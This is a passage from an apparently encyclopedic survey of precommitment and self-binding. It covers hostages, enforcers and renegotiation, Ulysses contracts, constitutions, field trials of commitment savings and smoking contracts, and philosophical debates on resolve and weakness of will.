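However, if the driver can sell the watch, he may take the fare and keep the watch too. The economist Oliver Williamson argued that a good hostage is worth a great deal to the giver and little to the holder. In his example, a king who loves his two daughters equally has to send one abroad as a hostage, and he should send the plainer one because her captor will be less tempted to keep her. This conflicts with the aim of compensating the holder, since a hostage valuable enough to cover the driver's loss is also one he might want to keep.

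The holder can still use a hostage for extortion even if it has little value to him. If the traveller values his watch at 60, he would pay up to 60 to get it back when they reach town. The driver can demand 50 instead of the agreed 10, and if the watch is worthless to him, he loses nothing by threatening to throw it away. The traveller would do better to hand over something he values at only a little more than 10, which binds him just as well and exposes him to less extortion.

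In *Credible Commitments*, which is mainly about firms, Williamson (1983) observed that credible commitments and credible threats both tend to appear alongside irreversible, specialised investments, but that commitments support exchange while threats are part of rivalry. For example, a supplier may hesitate to build a factory that can make parts for only one customer. The customer can reassure the supplier by buying machinery that is useless without those parts. The customer would then lose the machinery's value if it abandoned the supplier, though the supplier could not use the machinery itself.

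A secret can also serve as a hostage. Schelling describes a kidnapper who would like to free his prisoner but fears that the prisoner will inform on him. The prisoner is willing to promise silence, but once free he will have no reason to keep his word. To give himself one, he can confess to something he could be blackmailed for or, if he has never done such a thing, do one in front of the kidnapper. He then has a reason to keep his promise as long as exposure would hurt him more than informing would benefit him.

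Someone who takes a hostage can misjudge how much the giver values it. In *The Hostage Problem*, Friedman tells how King Stephen of England took John Marshal's second son, William, as security for an agreement. John used the time this gave him to bring in supplies and hire troops. When Stephen returned and threatened to kill the boy, John replied that he still had William's brother and could make more sons. Stephen could not bring himself to carry out the threat. Friedman compares Stephen with the wolf Fenris in Norse myth, who let the gods tie him up because the god Tyr had put a hand in his mouth as a pledge. The gods kept the wolf tied, and Tyr lost his hand.

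Stephen also made the mistake of not carrying out his threat, whereas the wolf Fenris did bite. A hostage binds the giver only if he expects the holder to inflict the loss, so a holder who is too kind to do so gains no security from the hostage.

### The power to be sued

A corporation's legal power to be sued serves much the same purpose as a hostage, because it makes lending to the corporation safe. A borrower who can be taken to court has in effect pledged what he owns, but he can go on using it. Schelling points out that this liability looks like a burden only once someone sues.

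A promise differs from the house buyer's bet in who can cancel it. The lender can release the borrower from a debt but normally does so only when it suits the lender, so the promise protects the person who relies on it. The buyer's bet is meant to put pressure on the seller and would be useless if the seller could cancel it, so the buyer has to make it with someone else.

Many promises can't be enforced in court. A contractor with no assets has nothing to lose in a lawsuit, and judges will not enforce an agreement between competitors to fix prices. In other cases nobody can see whether the promise was kept. Schelling observes that people then have to tie payment to something they can see, even if it isn't what they care about. An employer pays a salesman for his sales, not his effort, and someone who buys a vote in a secret ballot may have to pay only if the candidate wins. Penalties for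 smoking or overeating have the same weakness, since an enforcer can weigh a dieter but can't watch everything he eats.

Two parties with no court to enforce their agreement can sometimes divide the exchange into small steps. Schelling imagines two people who are each willing to give a million dollars to the Red Cross if the other does. Whoever gives second may be tempted to keep the money, and fear of this may prevent any agreement. If they take turns giving $10,000, neither risks more than $10,000 at a time, and each has a reason to continue because stopping would end the other's donations. The arrangement is weakest at the last step, when the person giving has no further donations to lose by cheating.

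Being unable to promise can also protect people. A voter who can't prove how he voted can't sell his vote or be forced to vote a certain way. Schelling considers coercion the most persuasive objection to giving people new legal powers to bind themselves. He cites a Los Angeles judge who offered a mother convicted of welfare fraud probation instead of six months in jail if she agreed to be sterilised. He also suggests that if the law made it easy to give up the right to divorce, a fiancé might demand that his partner do so, and nobody could be sure the choice was voluntary.

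The law offers no comparable help to people who want to bind only themselves. As Schelling explains, a legally binding promise needs a recipient, who can release the person who made it. Someone who promises himself never to smoke can therefore release himself whenever he wants a cigarette. Schelling adds that in the United States a guest at a weight-loss resort can agree to pay nothing unless the staff keep him there, but they cannot legally hold him once he asks to leave. The army can hold a man who enlists to acquire discipline, because it has its own interest in the contract.

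### Handing authority to someone else

Schelling lists relinquishing authority first among his tactics for self-command. The agent gives someone else the power to decide, so its later wishes no longer determine what happens. Ulysses gave his crew this power, and he could not argue with them during the voyage because they had wax in their ears.

Negotiators use the same tactic. In Schelling's version of the house sale, the buyer may be an agent whose board has authorised him to pay $16,000 and cannot meet again for several months. He may think the house is worth more, but the seller gains nothing by persuading him. Some trucks carry a sign saying that the driver does not control the alarm and locks, so robbers know that threatening him is pointless. At Yale, where Schelling was teaching, instructors could not change a grade once they had recorded it, so students had less reason to plead with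 them.

A human enforcer, unlike a rope, can decide whether to enforce. Waldron therefore questions whether a drinker who gives a friend his car keys meets Elster's definition of self-binding. Elster required the agent to set off a causal process in the outside world, but the keys stay out of reach only because the friend later decides to keep them. The drinker therefore no longer fully controls his own precommitment. Rothwell finds this objection odd, because a person who expects his will to fail has good reason to want the matter out of his control.

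Waldron's observation matters even if the arrangement counts as precommitment. The friend's judgement helps when a child needs a doctor, but it can also fail, because the friend may believe a false story or get tired of arguing. The drinker still faces a risk of bad judgement, though a smaller one because the friend is sober.

Sánchez-Cuenca argues that giving an agency more independence makes a government's commitment more credible, but also makes the agency more likely to use its power against the government. A central bank must be able to ignore the finance minister to reassure anyone about inflation, but it may then also pursue aims that he never intended to give it.

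### Renegotiation

An outside enforcer can hold an agent to a commitment only while the enforcer is still willing to do so. The two may later renegotiate and agree to drop the commitment, and they will be inclined to do this whenever both would gain from it.

The house buyer's bet is flawed because, as Schelling points out, the seller can pay the third party to cancel it. The third party can expect to collect nothing from the bet, since it keeps the buyer from paying more than $16,000. The seller can offer the third party a modest sum, say $200, and threaten to accept $16,000 if he refuses. The third party then chooses between $200 and nothing. Once he accepts, the buyer would again pay up to $20,000.

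The same thing can happen to the agent with the 6 and the 10. Suppose it has promised to pay a friend an immediate fine of 2 if it takes the 6. While the fine stands, the agent waits for the 10, which it values at 5 on day 1, and the friend receives nothing. But if the friend accepts 0.5 to waive the fine, the agent can take the 6 and keep 5.5. Any payment between 0 and 1 would leave them both better off.

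A larger fine would not prevent this. If the fine were 200, the agent would still refuse to pay it, the friend would still receive nothing by insisting, and they could still agree on 0.5. The penalty thresholds worked out above apply only if the enforcer is certain to insist. The bargain hurts the earlier agent, which on day 0 would much rather have had the 10 but can no longer object.

Hostages are open to the same bargaining. If the traveller refuses to pay the fare of 10, the driver is left with a watch that may be worthless to him. The traveller can then offer 3 for its return. If he expects the driver to accept, he breaks his promise, because he would have 97 instead of the 90 left after paying the full fare. A holder who does not want to keep a hostage is unlikely to steal it, but for the same reason may sell it back cheaply.

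One remedy is to choose an enforcer whom nobody can reach in time, like the directors who cannot meet for months. The buyer could also make bets with so many people that finding them all and buying them out would cost more than the release was worth. Schelling imagines firms that specialise in holding such commitments and whose business depends on a reputation for never renegotiating. Such a firm would turn down the $200 because accepting it would drive away future customers.

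An enforcer who cares about the plan may also refuse to release the agent. In the example with the fine, the agent will pay at most 1 for its release. If the friend would give up more than 1 to see the agent wait, they cannot agree on a price. This gives a worried spouse an advantage over a stranger as an enforcer, although a spouse may find it harder to watch the agent suffer.

Sometimes both sides want to cancel a commitment but can't. After a threat has failed to deter, both would benefit from forgetting it. But Schelling observes that if the person who made the threat has staked his reputation on it, he needs a way to back down that does not make his next threat worthless. The two sides may also disagree about how he should back down, because each way leaves them with different outcomes. This is how a union and an employer can end up in a strike that neither wants. Leaving a loophole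 beforehand would make it easier to back down, but if the other side saw it, they would take the threat less seriously.

### Whose word counts

An enforcer who refuses to renegotiate has to disregard what the agent now says. This is easiest to justify when the agent will soon be grateful. Schelling imagines a patient allergic to anaesthesia who signs a request, before witnesses, that the surgeons continue however much he begs them to stop. Schelling expects the surgeons to honour the request, because by the time anyone could punish them, the pain will have passed and the patient will again want what he wanted when he signed.

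Psychiatric patients sometimes make a similar arrangement, often called a Ulysses contract. A person with schizophrenia who tends to stop taking medication when he feels well may sign an advance directive while he is competent, asking his doctors to treat him during a later episode even if he refuses. The directive takes effect when he is no longer legally competent, so in principle his doctors have to decide only whether his later judgement is sound, rather than choose between two sound judgements.

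That decision can be difficult, and the consequences of a mistake are serious. Schelling discusses the legal scholar Rebecca Dresser's 1982 analysis of contracts that would let a psychiatrist commit a patient to an institution against his later wishes. Such a contract might be best for the patient but still conflict with constitutional protections, including the right to travel and the ban on involuntary servitude. Andreou calls Ulysses contracts particularly controversial, but she thinks they may be useful beyond mental illness. They seem to her especially appropriate when each lapse does almost no harm by itself and only many lapses together cause damage.

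In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit describes a harder case, in which the later agent is neither ill nor in pain. A young Russian socialist in the nineteenth century will inherit vast estates in several years. He plans to give the land to the peasants, but he knows that his ideals may fade. He signs a document that will give the land away automatically and can be revoked only with his wife's consent. He then asks her to promise never to consent, even if he begs her to. He tells her that his ideals are essential to him, and that if he loses them, she should think that he has ceased to exist.

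In middle age he changes his mind and asks her to revoke the document. Normally the person who received a promise can release the person who made it, but Parfit suggests that she might reasonably deny that he can release her. She made the promise to the young man, and she may feel that only he could release her from it. If the man asking her now is no longer that young man in the way that matters, no one can release her from the promise.

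The young Russian has a good claim on his wife. He foresaw this change, explained why he would regard it as corruption, and arranged for someone he trusted to resist it. His older self has learned nothing new about the land or the peasants. If he had discovered that creditors would seize the land from them, she could argue that the young man would also have wanted her to revoke the document.

But the older man can say that he has grown out of a young man's illusions, and his wife has no neutral way to decide whether the younger or the older man is the corrupted one. The idea that he has become someone else also helps him as much as it hurts him, because it is then unclear why the youth was entitled to give away his estate. Schelling's surgical patient raises no such difficulty, because the person who signed the request returns when the operation is over, whereas the young Russian may never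 return to thank his wife.

### Binding other people

If the wife is right, the young Russian bound someone else, the man who would later have his name and his land. Elster came to a similar conclusion about constitutions. In *Ulysses and the Sirens* he had suggested that voters might use periodic elections to protect themselves against their own impulsiveness. In *Ulysses Unbound* (2000), as Rothwell recounts, he called this a mistake and wrote that no electorate had ever done anything of the kind.

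Elster gave two reasons for his change of mind. First, a constitution may bind other people and not those who write it. Its framers restrict later generations who never agreed to it, and they may also use it to restrict their opponents. Second, a person tempted to drink has a part that can plan ahead and restrain the rest, but no group in society has an inherent claim to play that part for everyone else.

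Constitutions may also fail to bind anyone. Ulysses can rely on ropes and a crew, but a society has almost nothing outside itself to hold it. Elster's exceptions were bodies such as the International Monetary Fund, and even these can only make it more expensive for a country to break a commitment. Amendment rules that are too strict may also stop a country from saving itself in an emergency, while rules that are too loose may not stop it from harming itself.

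Sánchez-Cuenca illustrates the first reason with two invented governments that both amend the constitution. The first has strict religious views and bans Sunday shopping. It doesn't want the shops to open anyway, so the ban restricts only shopkeepers and future governments. The second forbids subsidies to state-owned companies. Only this government binds itself as Ulysses did, because it expects to be tempted to rescue the companies when they lose money, and their managers know this.

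He adds that a rule that is hard to repeal is usually hard to pass, so the most credible commitments are the least likely to be made. Germany's Basic Law forbids changing certain fundamental articles, but he argues that a legislature could first amend the article that contains the prohibition.

Rothwell thinks that Elster conceded too much. In her view, people can have commitments that they did not choose, and a constitution commits a country's present citizens whether or not they had any say in it. This may be a reasonable use of the word "commitment", but it does not supply the justification that self-binding was supposed to provide. Unlike Ulysses, who ordered the ropes himself and so can hardly complain about them, the shopkeepers did not ask to be bound.

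### Field trials

Since the early 2000s, economists have offered real commitment devices to thousands of people. *Tying Odysseus to the Mast* (Ashraf, Karlan and Yin, 2006) describes an experiment with a bank in the Philippines, which created a locked savings account. Customers could not withdraw their money until they reached a date or an amount they had chosen. The economists surveyed 1,777 current and former clients. A month later, the bank offered the account to 710 of them, chosen at random, and 202 (28.4 per cent) accepted.

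After a year, average savings at the bank among everyone offered the account, including the large majority who turned it down, had risen by about 80 per cent relative to a control group. If the offer did not change the savings of those who declined, savings must have risen by about 280 per cent among those who accepted. Ashraf and colleagues had asked people to choose between hypothetical rewards at different dates. Women who were more patient about distant choices than about immediate ones were more likely to open an account, as one would expect if they foresaw their own preference reversals.

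Some customers may have wanted protection from other people as well as from themselves. *Commitment Savings Products in the Philippines*, a related paper by Ashraf, Karlan and Yin, found that married women with little bargaining power at home spent 1,457 pesos more on goods such as sewing machines and kitchen appliances when the bank offered them the account. A woman whose savings are locked can truthfully tell her husband that she can't give him the money. In that case the account works more like the house buyer's bet than like the mast.

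Giné, Karlan and Zinman (2010) tested a penalty in *Put Your Money Where Your Butt Is*, also in the Philippines. Smokers could deposit money in an account for six months and then take a urine test for nicotine. They got their money back if they passed, and it went to charity if they failed. Only 11 per cent of the smokers offered the account took it. Those offered it were 3 percentage points more likely to pass the test than a control group, and the difference persisted in a surprise test at twelve months. If the offer affected only those who signed up, it raised their chance of passing by about 27 percentage points.

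The design solves several of the problems described above. The smoker pays before he is tempted, so nobody has to collect from him later. The test measures something close to smoking itself. The charity does not deal with the smoker directly, so he has little chance to buy his way out. However, the penalty can come as much as six months after the cigarette, which makes it weaker for the people who discount the future most.

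People may also choose a penalty that is too small. Anett John's *When Commitment Fails* (2020) describes a trial in which low-income savers in the Philippines agreed to make regular deposits and chose what they would forfeit if they stopped. The offer greatly increased bank savings on average, but 55 per cent of those who opened an account defaulted and lost money. The problem was worst among people who knew that they had trouble with self-control but underestimated how much.

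The agent with the 6 and the 10 can make the same mistake. Suppose it expects to value delayed rewards at 55 per cent of their immediate worth on day 1, but will actually value them at 50 per cent. It predicts that the 10 will be worth 5.5, concludes that any fine above 0.5 will make it wait, and chooses 0.75. On day 1 the 10 is worth only 5, while the 6 minus the fine is worth 5.25, so the agent gives in and pays the fine. It would have been better off with no fine, because it would have kept the full 6, or with a fine above 1, because it would have waited for the 10.

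Some savers may default because of illness or a lost job rather than this kind of misjudgement. But *Healthcare Appointments as Commitment Devices* (Derksen et al., 2025) reports a similar pattern in an effort to get men in Malawi to take an HIV test. Many of the men who chose to put down a deposit lost it. Offering men an appointment, with no money at stake, more than doubled the rate of testing.

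The evidence on weight and exercise is weaker. A 2019 systematic review of commitment devices for weight loss combined three trials with 409 participants and found an average short-term difference of 1.5 kilograms, with a wide margin of error. A 2023 meta-analysis of exercise programmes based on behavioural economics, not all of which used commitments, found a small effect that disappeared after the programmes ended. However, in a trial at a large American company, Royer, Stehr and Sydnor (2015) found that workers who were paid to use the gym, and then offered a contract to keep going with their own money at stake, were still exercising more several years later. Payment alone had only a modest long-term effect.

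In most trials, between 10 and 30 per cent of people accept a commitment contract. Economists have often taken acceptance as a sign of self-knowledge, because a person who expected to keep to the plan anyway would have no reason to risk money on it. Laibson's test for pure commitment relies on similar reasoning.

*Who Chooses Commitment?* (Carrera et al., 2022) casts doubt on this inference. The researchers offered 1,248 gym members contracts that would cost them money if they went too rarely. Many accepted, and they did exercise more. The researchers also offered contracts that penalised people for going too often, and about half of those who accepted a contract to exercise more also accepted one to exercise less. It is hard to see why the same person would need both, so some people may have misunderstood the offer, chosen carelessly or wanted to please the researchers.

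The researchers also measured how far people's gym visits fell short of their own predictions and plans. The size of the shortfall had little to do with who accepted a contract. Demand for the contracts fell among members who were given information that made them more aware of the problem. It should have risen if people wanted contracts because of their own weakness. Perhaps those who saw the problem clearly realised that they would probably lose the money. Carrera and colleagues estimated that offering the contracts left members worse off on balance, and that paying people a fixed amount for each visit would have produced the same increase in exercise more efficiently.

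## Resolve against temptation

A firm decision is the cheapest form of commitment because it requires no deposit, and it has no enforcer who could be bought off. If decisions held reliably, the smokers and gym members in the field trials would have had no reason to risk their money. Likewise, the modern Ulysses, who expects to prefer the bar by the time he reaches it, could decide at five o'clock to go home and then walk past the bar at six.

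As Verbeek reports it, Elster's doubt that a decision alone can withstand temptation follows from a definition of preference, on which an agent prefers x to y if and only if it chooses x when it can have either. Suppose Ulysses has decided to walk past the bar on his way home. If he prefers the bar when he reaches it at six, then by definition he goes in. If he walks past, he must have preferred home, and he didn't need the decision. The decision makes no difference in either case, so if he wants to get home, he must take another street. Elster allowed in 1979 that a decision alone might sometimes hold, but it is hard to see how it could on this definition.

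Andreou describes a similar worry about commitment in general, that it seems redundant if the agent prefers the option it has committed to and irrational if the agent prefers something else. Her reply, like Verbeek's, begins by separating preference from choice. People also act from habit, on autopilot or by following through on a plan without reconsidering it, so a man can believe that going to the bar would be better tonight and still end up at home. This makes it possible to act against a preference, but it doesn't explain how a decision could bring that about, or why doing so would be sensible rather than absent-minded.

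### A decision that removes the option

Scott Shapiro holds that a genuine decision removes the alternative. This view preserves Elster's link between preference and choice. At six, Ulysses may wish he could join his friends, but he can do only one thing, so doing it is trivially rational.

Verbeek objects that this would make weakness of will impossible. His more basic objection is that Shapiro has explained why Ulysses cannot enter the bar, when the question was why he should not. On Shapiro's account, Ulysses would walk home even if the singing left him unable to think sensibly.

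The account also leaves no room for reconsidering, because if Ulysses went in after a second thought, that would only show that his decision had not been genuine. He cannot use the theory either, because at five o'clock he cannot tell whether his decision is genuine.

Some people do try to make decisions of this strength. *Unbreakable Resolutions as an Effective Tactic for Self-Control*, which draws on the lives of Gandhi and a Prussian prince, describes resolutions meant to make an action virtually certain without much help from other tactics. The article classes them as commitment devices, but they are closer to resolve in the sense used here because they leave the person's options unchanged. Its definition also allows for outcomes that don't match the intention, which Shapiro could not allow for in a genuine decision.

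### Plans and regret

Under Michael Bratman's theory of planning, the bar is still an option for Ulysses, but he has grounds not to consider it. People who plan settle some things early and leave the details for later. Verbeek's example is a plan to attend a conference, which leaves open which sessions to attend and what to have for breakfast. The planner still has to solve further problems, such as how to get there, and the plan excludes some options, such as a faculty meeting at the same time. He could still go to the meeting, but he should not consider it as long as he has the plan.

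Plans can do this only if they resist reconsideration, so Ulysses needs a reason to reconsider at six. He doesn't have one, because he knew at five that his friends would call him in and that he would want to join them, and he has already taken that preference into account.

Bratman also appeals to regret. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he thinks planners should take seriously how they will see things when the plan is finished, or at suitable stages along the way. Ulysses can expect to wake up sorry if he goes to the bar, but not if he goes home. Anticipating regret is especially useful when each departure from a plan looks harmless. A worker who spends one month's retirement contribution will hardly notice the difference, but he will regret doing so every month. Bratman allows exceptions, since people sometimes regret things they were right to do.

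Unlike the rest of the theory, regret gives Ulysses a reason to go home even if he has never decided anything, because, as Verbeek points out, he can expect to feel it whether he considers the matter at five or at six. Regret could therefore help him if he did reconsider, but only if he still cared enough about the next morning. This can fail for the agent who can have 6 units on day 1 or 10 on day 2. On day 1 it values waiting at 5, because it gives half weight to anything it will feel on day 2, including regret. Regret will make it wait only if it would be as bad as losing more than 2 units on day 2, and a fine due that day would also have to exceed 2 units.

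In more recent work, Bratman has moved away from the idea that a rational planner acts against its current preferences. He suggests that when an agent ought to stick to a plan, it may be under rational pressure to change its current preferences. This brings him closer to Elster, since a planner that responded to the pressure would then be doing what it preferred.

### Keeping the question closed

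In *How Is Strength of Will Possible?*, Richard Holton asks how people manage to stick to a decision when they badly want to do something else. He separates weakness of will from acting against one's better judgement. A man who is convinced he should give up meat but has never intended to is inconsistent but not weak-willed, whereas he would be weak-willed if he had vowed many times to give it up and gave in whenever he saw a steak. For Holton, a resolution is an intention that someone forms partly to defeat desires they expect to have later. Weakness of will is unreasonably revising a resolution because of those desires.

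The word "unreasonably" is needed because persistence can also be a fault. Holton imagines someone who resolves to go without water for two days just to see what it feels like. After a day, he is far thirstier than he expected. He would not be weak to give up at that point, because continuing would be stubborn.

Holton considers whether beliefs and desires alone could explain strength of will. A smoker wants to quit soon, but she also wants each cigarette as it comes, and she can always satisfy both desires by quitting after the next one. She would have a reason to refuse this cigarette if she believed refusing it would lead her to quit for good and smoking it would mean she never did. Ainslie's view of willpower as bargaining among a person's successive selves relies on beliefs of this kind. But both beliefs are doubtful, because refusing may become harder during the first few weeks and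 many people succeed only after several attempts. Holton's main objection is that resisting temptation takes effort and doesn't feel like one desire outweighing another.

Holton thinks the effort of resisting temptation goes into not reconsidering. Someone who reconsiders a resolution suspends it, even if they end up confirming it. This is dangerous under temptation, which often changes a person's judgement as well as their desires. He compares it to taking the bolts out of a sluice gate just to feel the force of the water. If Ulysses reconsiders at the door, he will probably go in, and probably think he is right to.

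Ulysses doesn't have to put the bar out of his mind entirely, which would be hard. Holton distinguishes reconsidering a resolution from rehearsing it, which means remembering the resolution and perhaps the reasons for it without putting it in doubt. A smoker who is quitting has to rehearse her resolution sometimes, or she might light a cigarette out of habit. Holton argues that people can control whether they reconsider even if they can't control what comes to mind. Someone told not to think of the number two will think of it at once, but most people can easily obey an instruction not to multiply two large numbers, because the multiplication takes several steps and they can decline to take them. Changing one's mind about a cigarette may also take several steps.

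In experiments by the psychologist Walter Mischel, children could ring a bell to get one cookie, or get two if they waited for an adult to come in. Mischel expected the sight of the reward to help them wait, but children who could see either reward did much worse than those who could not. Some of the most successful children occasionally reminded themselves that they were waiting for two cookies, and spent the rest of the time singing, covering their eyes or playing with their hands and feet, and one took a nap. This offers some support for Holton's account, though the distractions may have worked simply by making the children want the cookie less.

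Holton also cited experiments in which people gave up sooner on a puzzle after resisting chocolate, which suggested that willpower tires like a muscle. Large replications have since found little or no effect. Holton's idea about reconsideration did not depend on the original experiments, and he noted himself that they gave no evidence for it.

A more serious problem is what keeps a person from reopening the question. In a later book, Holton described a resolution as two intentions, one to do something and another not to let anything deflect the first. Liberman (2016) argues in *Reconsidering Resolutions* that temptation should weaken both. When Ulysses hears his friends, he seems to have a reason to go in. If he is rational, he can go in only by giving up his intention to go home, so he seems to have an equally strong reason to give that up. The same then applies to his intention not to reconsider.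 Liberman proposes replacing the second intention with a desire, which she thinks can block temptation where an intention cannot.

Her argument shows that a second intention cannot be a separate barrier immune to temptation. But a second intention may still be useful if reconsidering takes time. Ulysses has to hold out only until he has passed the door, which he may do before he finishes changing his mind. A smoker with cigarettes in her pocket, however, has to hold out all day.

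### The better-placed judge

Holton explains how a person can keep a question closed. Govert den Hartogh's *The authority of intention* (2004) addresses why a person should treat an earlier decision as settled. In Verbeek's summary of den Hartogh's view, a past decision has the same kind of authority as a doctor. A patient takes the antibiotics without reconsidering the case because the doctor is better placed to judge it, but she would reconsider if the doctor prescribed large amounts of cocaine for a cold. Similarly, Ulysses at six o'clock should defer to the decision he made at five, because he had more time then and was not standing outside a bar.

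Suppose, for illustration, that Ulysses judges correctly 80 per cent of the time in the office and 60 per cent of the time at the door, and that his errors are independent. When the two judgements disagree, one of them must be right. Only the office judgement is right in 0.8 × 0.4, or 32 per cent, of all cases, and only the door judgement is right in 0.2 × 0.6, or 12 per cent. The office judgement is therefore right in 32 of every 44 disagreements, or about 73 per cent. If he judged equally well in both places, it would be right in only half of them, and he would have no reason to defer to it.

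On this account, Ulysses can reconsider his decision and still not go into the bar. He can notice that he now prefers to go in, remember that he judges badly outside bars, and keep walking. But he should change his plan if he learns something he didn't know when he made it at five o'clock, for example if Penelope rings to say that she will be out until midnight.

The account also explains why Verbeek treats Ulysses differently from Mark, the eleven-year-old who expects to start liking girls. Only Ulysses has grounds to distrust his later judgement. Verbeek concludes that an agent who expects to judge well needs no commitment, while one who expects clouded judgement should make a decision. An agent who expects to be unable to act on either their judgement or their decision should use a precommitment device.

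A person's judgement when making a resolution may be worse than their judgement when tempted to break it. *Temptation and Preference-Based Instrumental Rationality* (2017) discusses Andreou's example of a woman who makes a well-informed resolution to give birth without an epidural, then asks for one during labour. Her later preference may be a better guide to what she really cares about. Severe pain can distort her judgement, but she also learns something from it that she could not fully know beforehand. How long a preference lasts cannot settle whether to trust it, since her wish for an epidural may be trustworthy even though, like Ulysses's wish for a drink, it soon passes.

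The same paper argues that many defences of resolve either fail or are unnecessary. Suppose that being rational means doing what best serves one's present preferences. At six, Ulysses may prefer a policy of going home every night to a policy of going to the bar every night. But he would rather go home every night except this one, so comparing the two policies gives him no reason to go home now. If being rational instead means serving deeper concerns that stay the same throughout the evening, and those concerns favour going home, then he should go home whether or not he has decided to.

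The paper allows one exception, which it illustrates with a coffee break. At the start, someone prefers watching one episode of a television series to watching none, and none to two. After the first episode, she prefers to watch a second. If she foresees this and cannot rely on her resolve, she watches nothing, even though at both times she prefers one episode to none. If her deeper concerns don't settle whether one episode or two would be better, she has a reason to pick one ranking and stick to it, because switching between them leaves her with no television.

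Ulysses may still need resolve even if his deeper concerns already favour going home. In that case, his decision doesn't make going home the right choice, but it may get him home if he can't see at six that the choice is right.

### Can deciding create a reason?

Bales and Handfield (2021) point out that an act can seem rational given what someone now believes and wants, but irrational given what they resolved earlier. Those who think it is rational to keep the resolution have to explain how having made it can matter. The bootstrapping objection is that it can't, because a decision would have to create a reason out of nothing.

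1. Leaving his decision aside, Ulysses has more reason at six to enter the bar than to go home.
2. Deciding at five changes nothing about the bar, his home or what will happen if he goes to either.
3. Only a change of that kind could give him a new reason to go home.
4. So his decision gives him no new reason to go home.
5. A decision can make it rational to go home only by giving him a reason to do so.
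6. So his decision cannot make it rational to go home.

The argument is appealing because rejecting it seems to make reasons too easy to create. On day 1, the agent choosing between 6 now and 10 later values taking the 6 at 6 and waiting at 5. If having decided to wait were a reason worth 2, the value of waiting would rise to 7. But if every decision added 2, the agent could raise an option worth 4.5 to 6.5, above one worth 6, just by deciding on it.

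Den Hartogh can reject the starting point by arguing that Ulysses already has a reason to avoid last-minute mistakes, and that his decision only makes this reason specific by telling him which way to walk. John Broome accepts that decisions create no reasons but denies that they need to. He distinguishes reasons, which can be outweighed, from requirements, which are strict. In Verbeek's illustration, someone aims at world domination and can achieve it only by killing 5,000 people. He is required either to kill them or to give up the aim, but he has no reason to kill them. Likewise, once Ulysses has decided to go home, he is required either to go home or to revise his decision. He makes a mistake if he enters the bar while still intending to go home.

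Broome's requirement does little against temptation, which usually works by making people change their minds. If Ulysses reconsiders at the door and drops his plan, he has met the requirement and can go in. Verbeek objects that the requirement doesn't explain why people should resist reconsidering their plans. Broome could add that a decision gives a weak reason not to reconsider, but then decisions would create reasons again.

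Verbeek's other objection is a case in which a decision does seem to create a reason. A mother has one treat and two equally deserving children, Peter and Jane. She decides to toss a coin and give the treat to Peter if it lands heads and to Jane if it lands tails. The coin lands tails, so it would now be unfair to give the treat to Peter, even though she could just as well have assigned heads to Jane. Broome replied in conversation that the treat should go to Jane because Peter would have received it if the coin had landed heads. Verbeek answers that this is true only because of the mother's decision.

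He concludes that people sometimes do create reasons by deciding, and that nothing is wrong with this. The example also counts against den Hartogh's claim that decisions have only the authority of a better-placed judge, since the mother knew no better before the toss than after it. It gives less support to the idea that Ulysses created a reason by deciding, because his decision did not set up a fair procedure, as the mother's did between two children who each had a claim to the treat. Verbeek is inclined to think that Ulysses's reasons come down to his poor judgement at the door.

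*The Normative Power of Resolutions* (Sun, 2023) defends the stronger view that resolving to do something gives a person a reason to do it, much as promising does. Sun's example is a gambler from Jean-Paul Sartre's *Being and Nothingness* who resolves to quit, but when he approaches the table the next day, he finds that the resolution doesn't restrain him. Sun accepts that people benefit from being able to carry out plans. But the gambler would keep those benefits after one lapse, so they can't explain why he is wrong to gamble this time. She thinks he is wrong because he ignores the reason he gave himself by resolving to quit.

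Sun thinks resolutions can create reasons just as promises do, and nobody objects that promises create reasons out of nothing. A promise to meet someone at the airport lapses if the flight is cancelled, and a resolution can similarly lapse when circumstances change. A resolution to watch television instead of finishing an urgent manuscript gives a reason to watch television, but that reason is too weak to make watching rational. On this view, Ulysses can reconsider and still find that his resolution gives him a reason to go home.

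However, the act of resolving may not contribute much. Sun says that a resolution gives a strong reason when it represents the person's authentic point of view, and a weak one when it does not, so perhaps it is mainly the point of view that outweighs the temptation. Schelling also raised the difficulty that someone who makes a promise to himself can release himself from it. Sun cites the reply that releasing oneself from a promise is different from breaking it. Ulysses may find this distinction hard to apply at the door, because he has a strong incentive to call a breach a release.

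Holton's answer relies on the difference between revising a resolution and reconsidering it. He imagines a young, healthy smoker who would be wise to give up soon. If she has resolved to stop next week, she has no reason to refuse this morning's cigarette. If she has resolved to stop today, it seems she should refuse it, even though the cigarette is just as pleasant and does no more harm. Holton considers whether she should keep her resolution to preserve her willpower and her confidence in it. He grants that both matter, but they won't always outweigh the pleasure of the cigarette.

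Holton defends the practice of not reconsidering because people who follow it are better at achieving their long-term goals. The smoker doesn't need to count her resolution as an extra reason, since she isn't weighing reasons at all. As Sun explains, this protection ends if she does reconsider and concludes that she should smoke. She can't then cite the resolution as a reason not to, because that would be bootstrapping. Holton, like Broome, leaves her free to smoke at that point, but he can explain why she should not have reconsidered.

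### Managing without plans

Sergio Tenenbaum and Diana Raffman doubt that resisting temptation requires plans or resolve. In an example quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, someone takes a break from writing an important memo and starts browsing the web. No single extra second of browsing will prevent him from finishing the memo, but enough of them will. Tenenbaum and Raffman argue that he only has to stop at some acceptable point. He may return to the memo at any moment, even if another second online would be better taken by itself, and he is rational if he does so often enough to finish. He doesn't have to choose a stopping time beforehand or keep to one he has chosen.

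Someone who works this way can reconsider as often as he likes, provided he stops in time. The view suits goals such as writing a book, where no single hour of work is essential. It is less helpful to the agent with the 6 and the 10, which has only one choice on day 1 and no later chance to compensate. It also gives little practical help to a procrastinator, who can always plan to use his permission a minute from now. Tenenbaum and Raffman describe what rationality requires, but people may still need a plan to achieve it.

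A plan can help even if the person doesn't keep to it. Sun reports Andreou's observation that resolutions can serve as "anchor points". Someone who has resolved to watch one episode may watch an hour longer than she meant to, but stop well before the end of the season.

Andreou suggests that precommitment devices may be a needless detour for agents capable of rational resolve. If so, agents might need them only to make up for irrational irresoluteness. Ulysses would then need the mast because of a defect that a rational captain need not share.

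The defect seems to be common. In the experiments in *Restricting Temptations*, people chose a larger, later reward more often when they could bind themselves to it in advance than when they had to rely on willpower. The most impulsive people were the most likely to benefit. *Self-control and SAT outcomes* reports two studies of nearly 20,000 American adolescents preparing for a college entrance exam. Those who used at least one self-control strategy practised more and scored higher than those who relied on willpower. Willpower was associated with slightly better results in the first study and worse ones in the second. Both studies were observational, and students who used strategies may have differed in other ways. The results are also compatible with Andreou's claim, since she is describing what a rational agent could do, and many adolescents may fall short of that.

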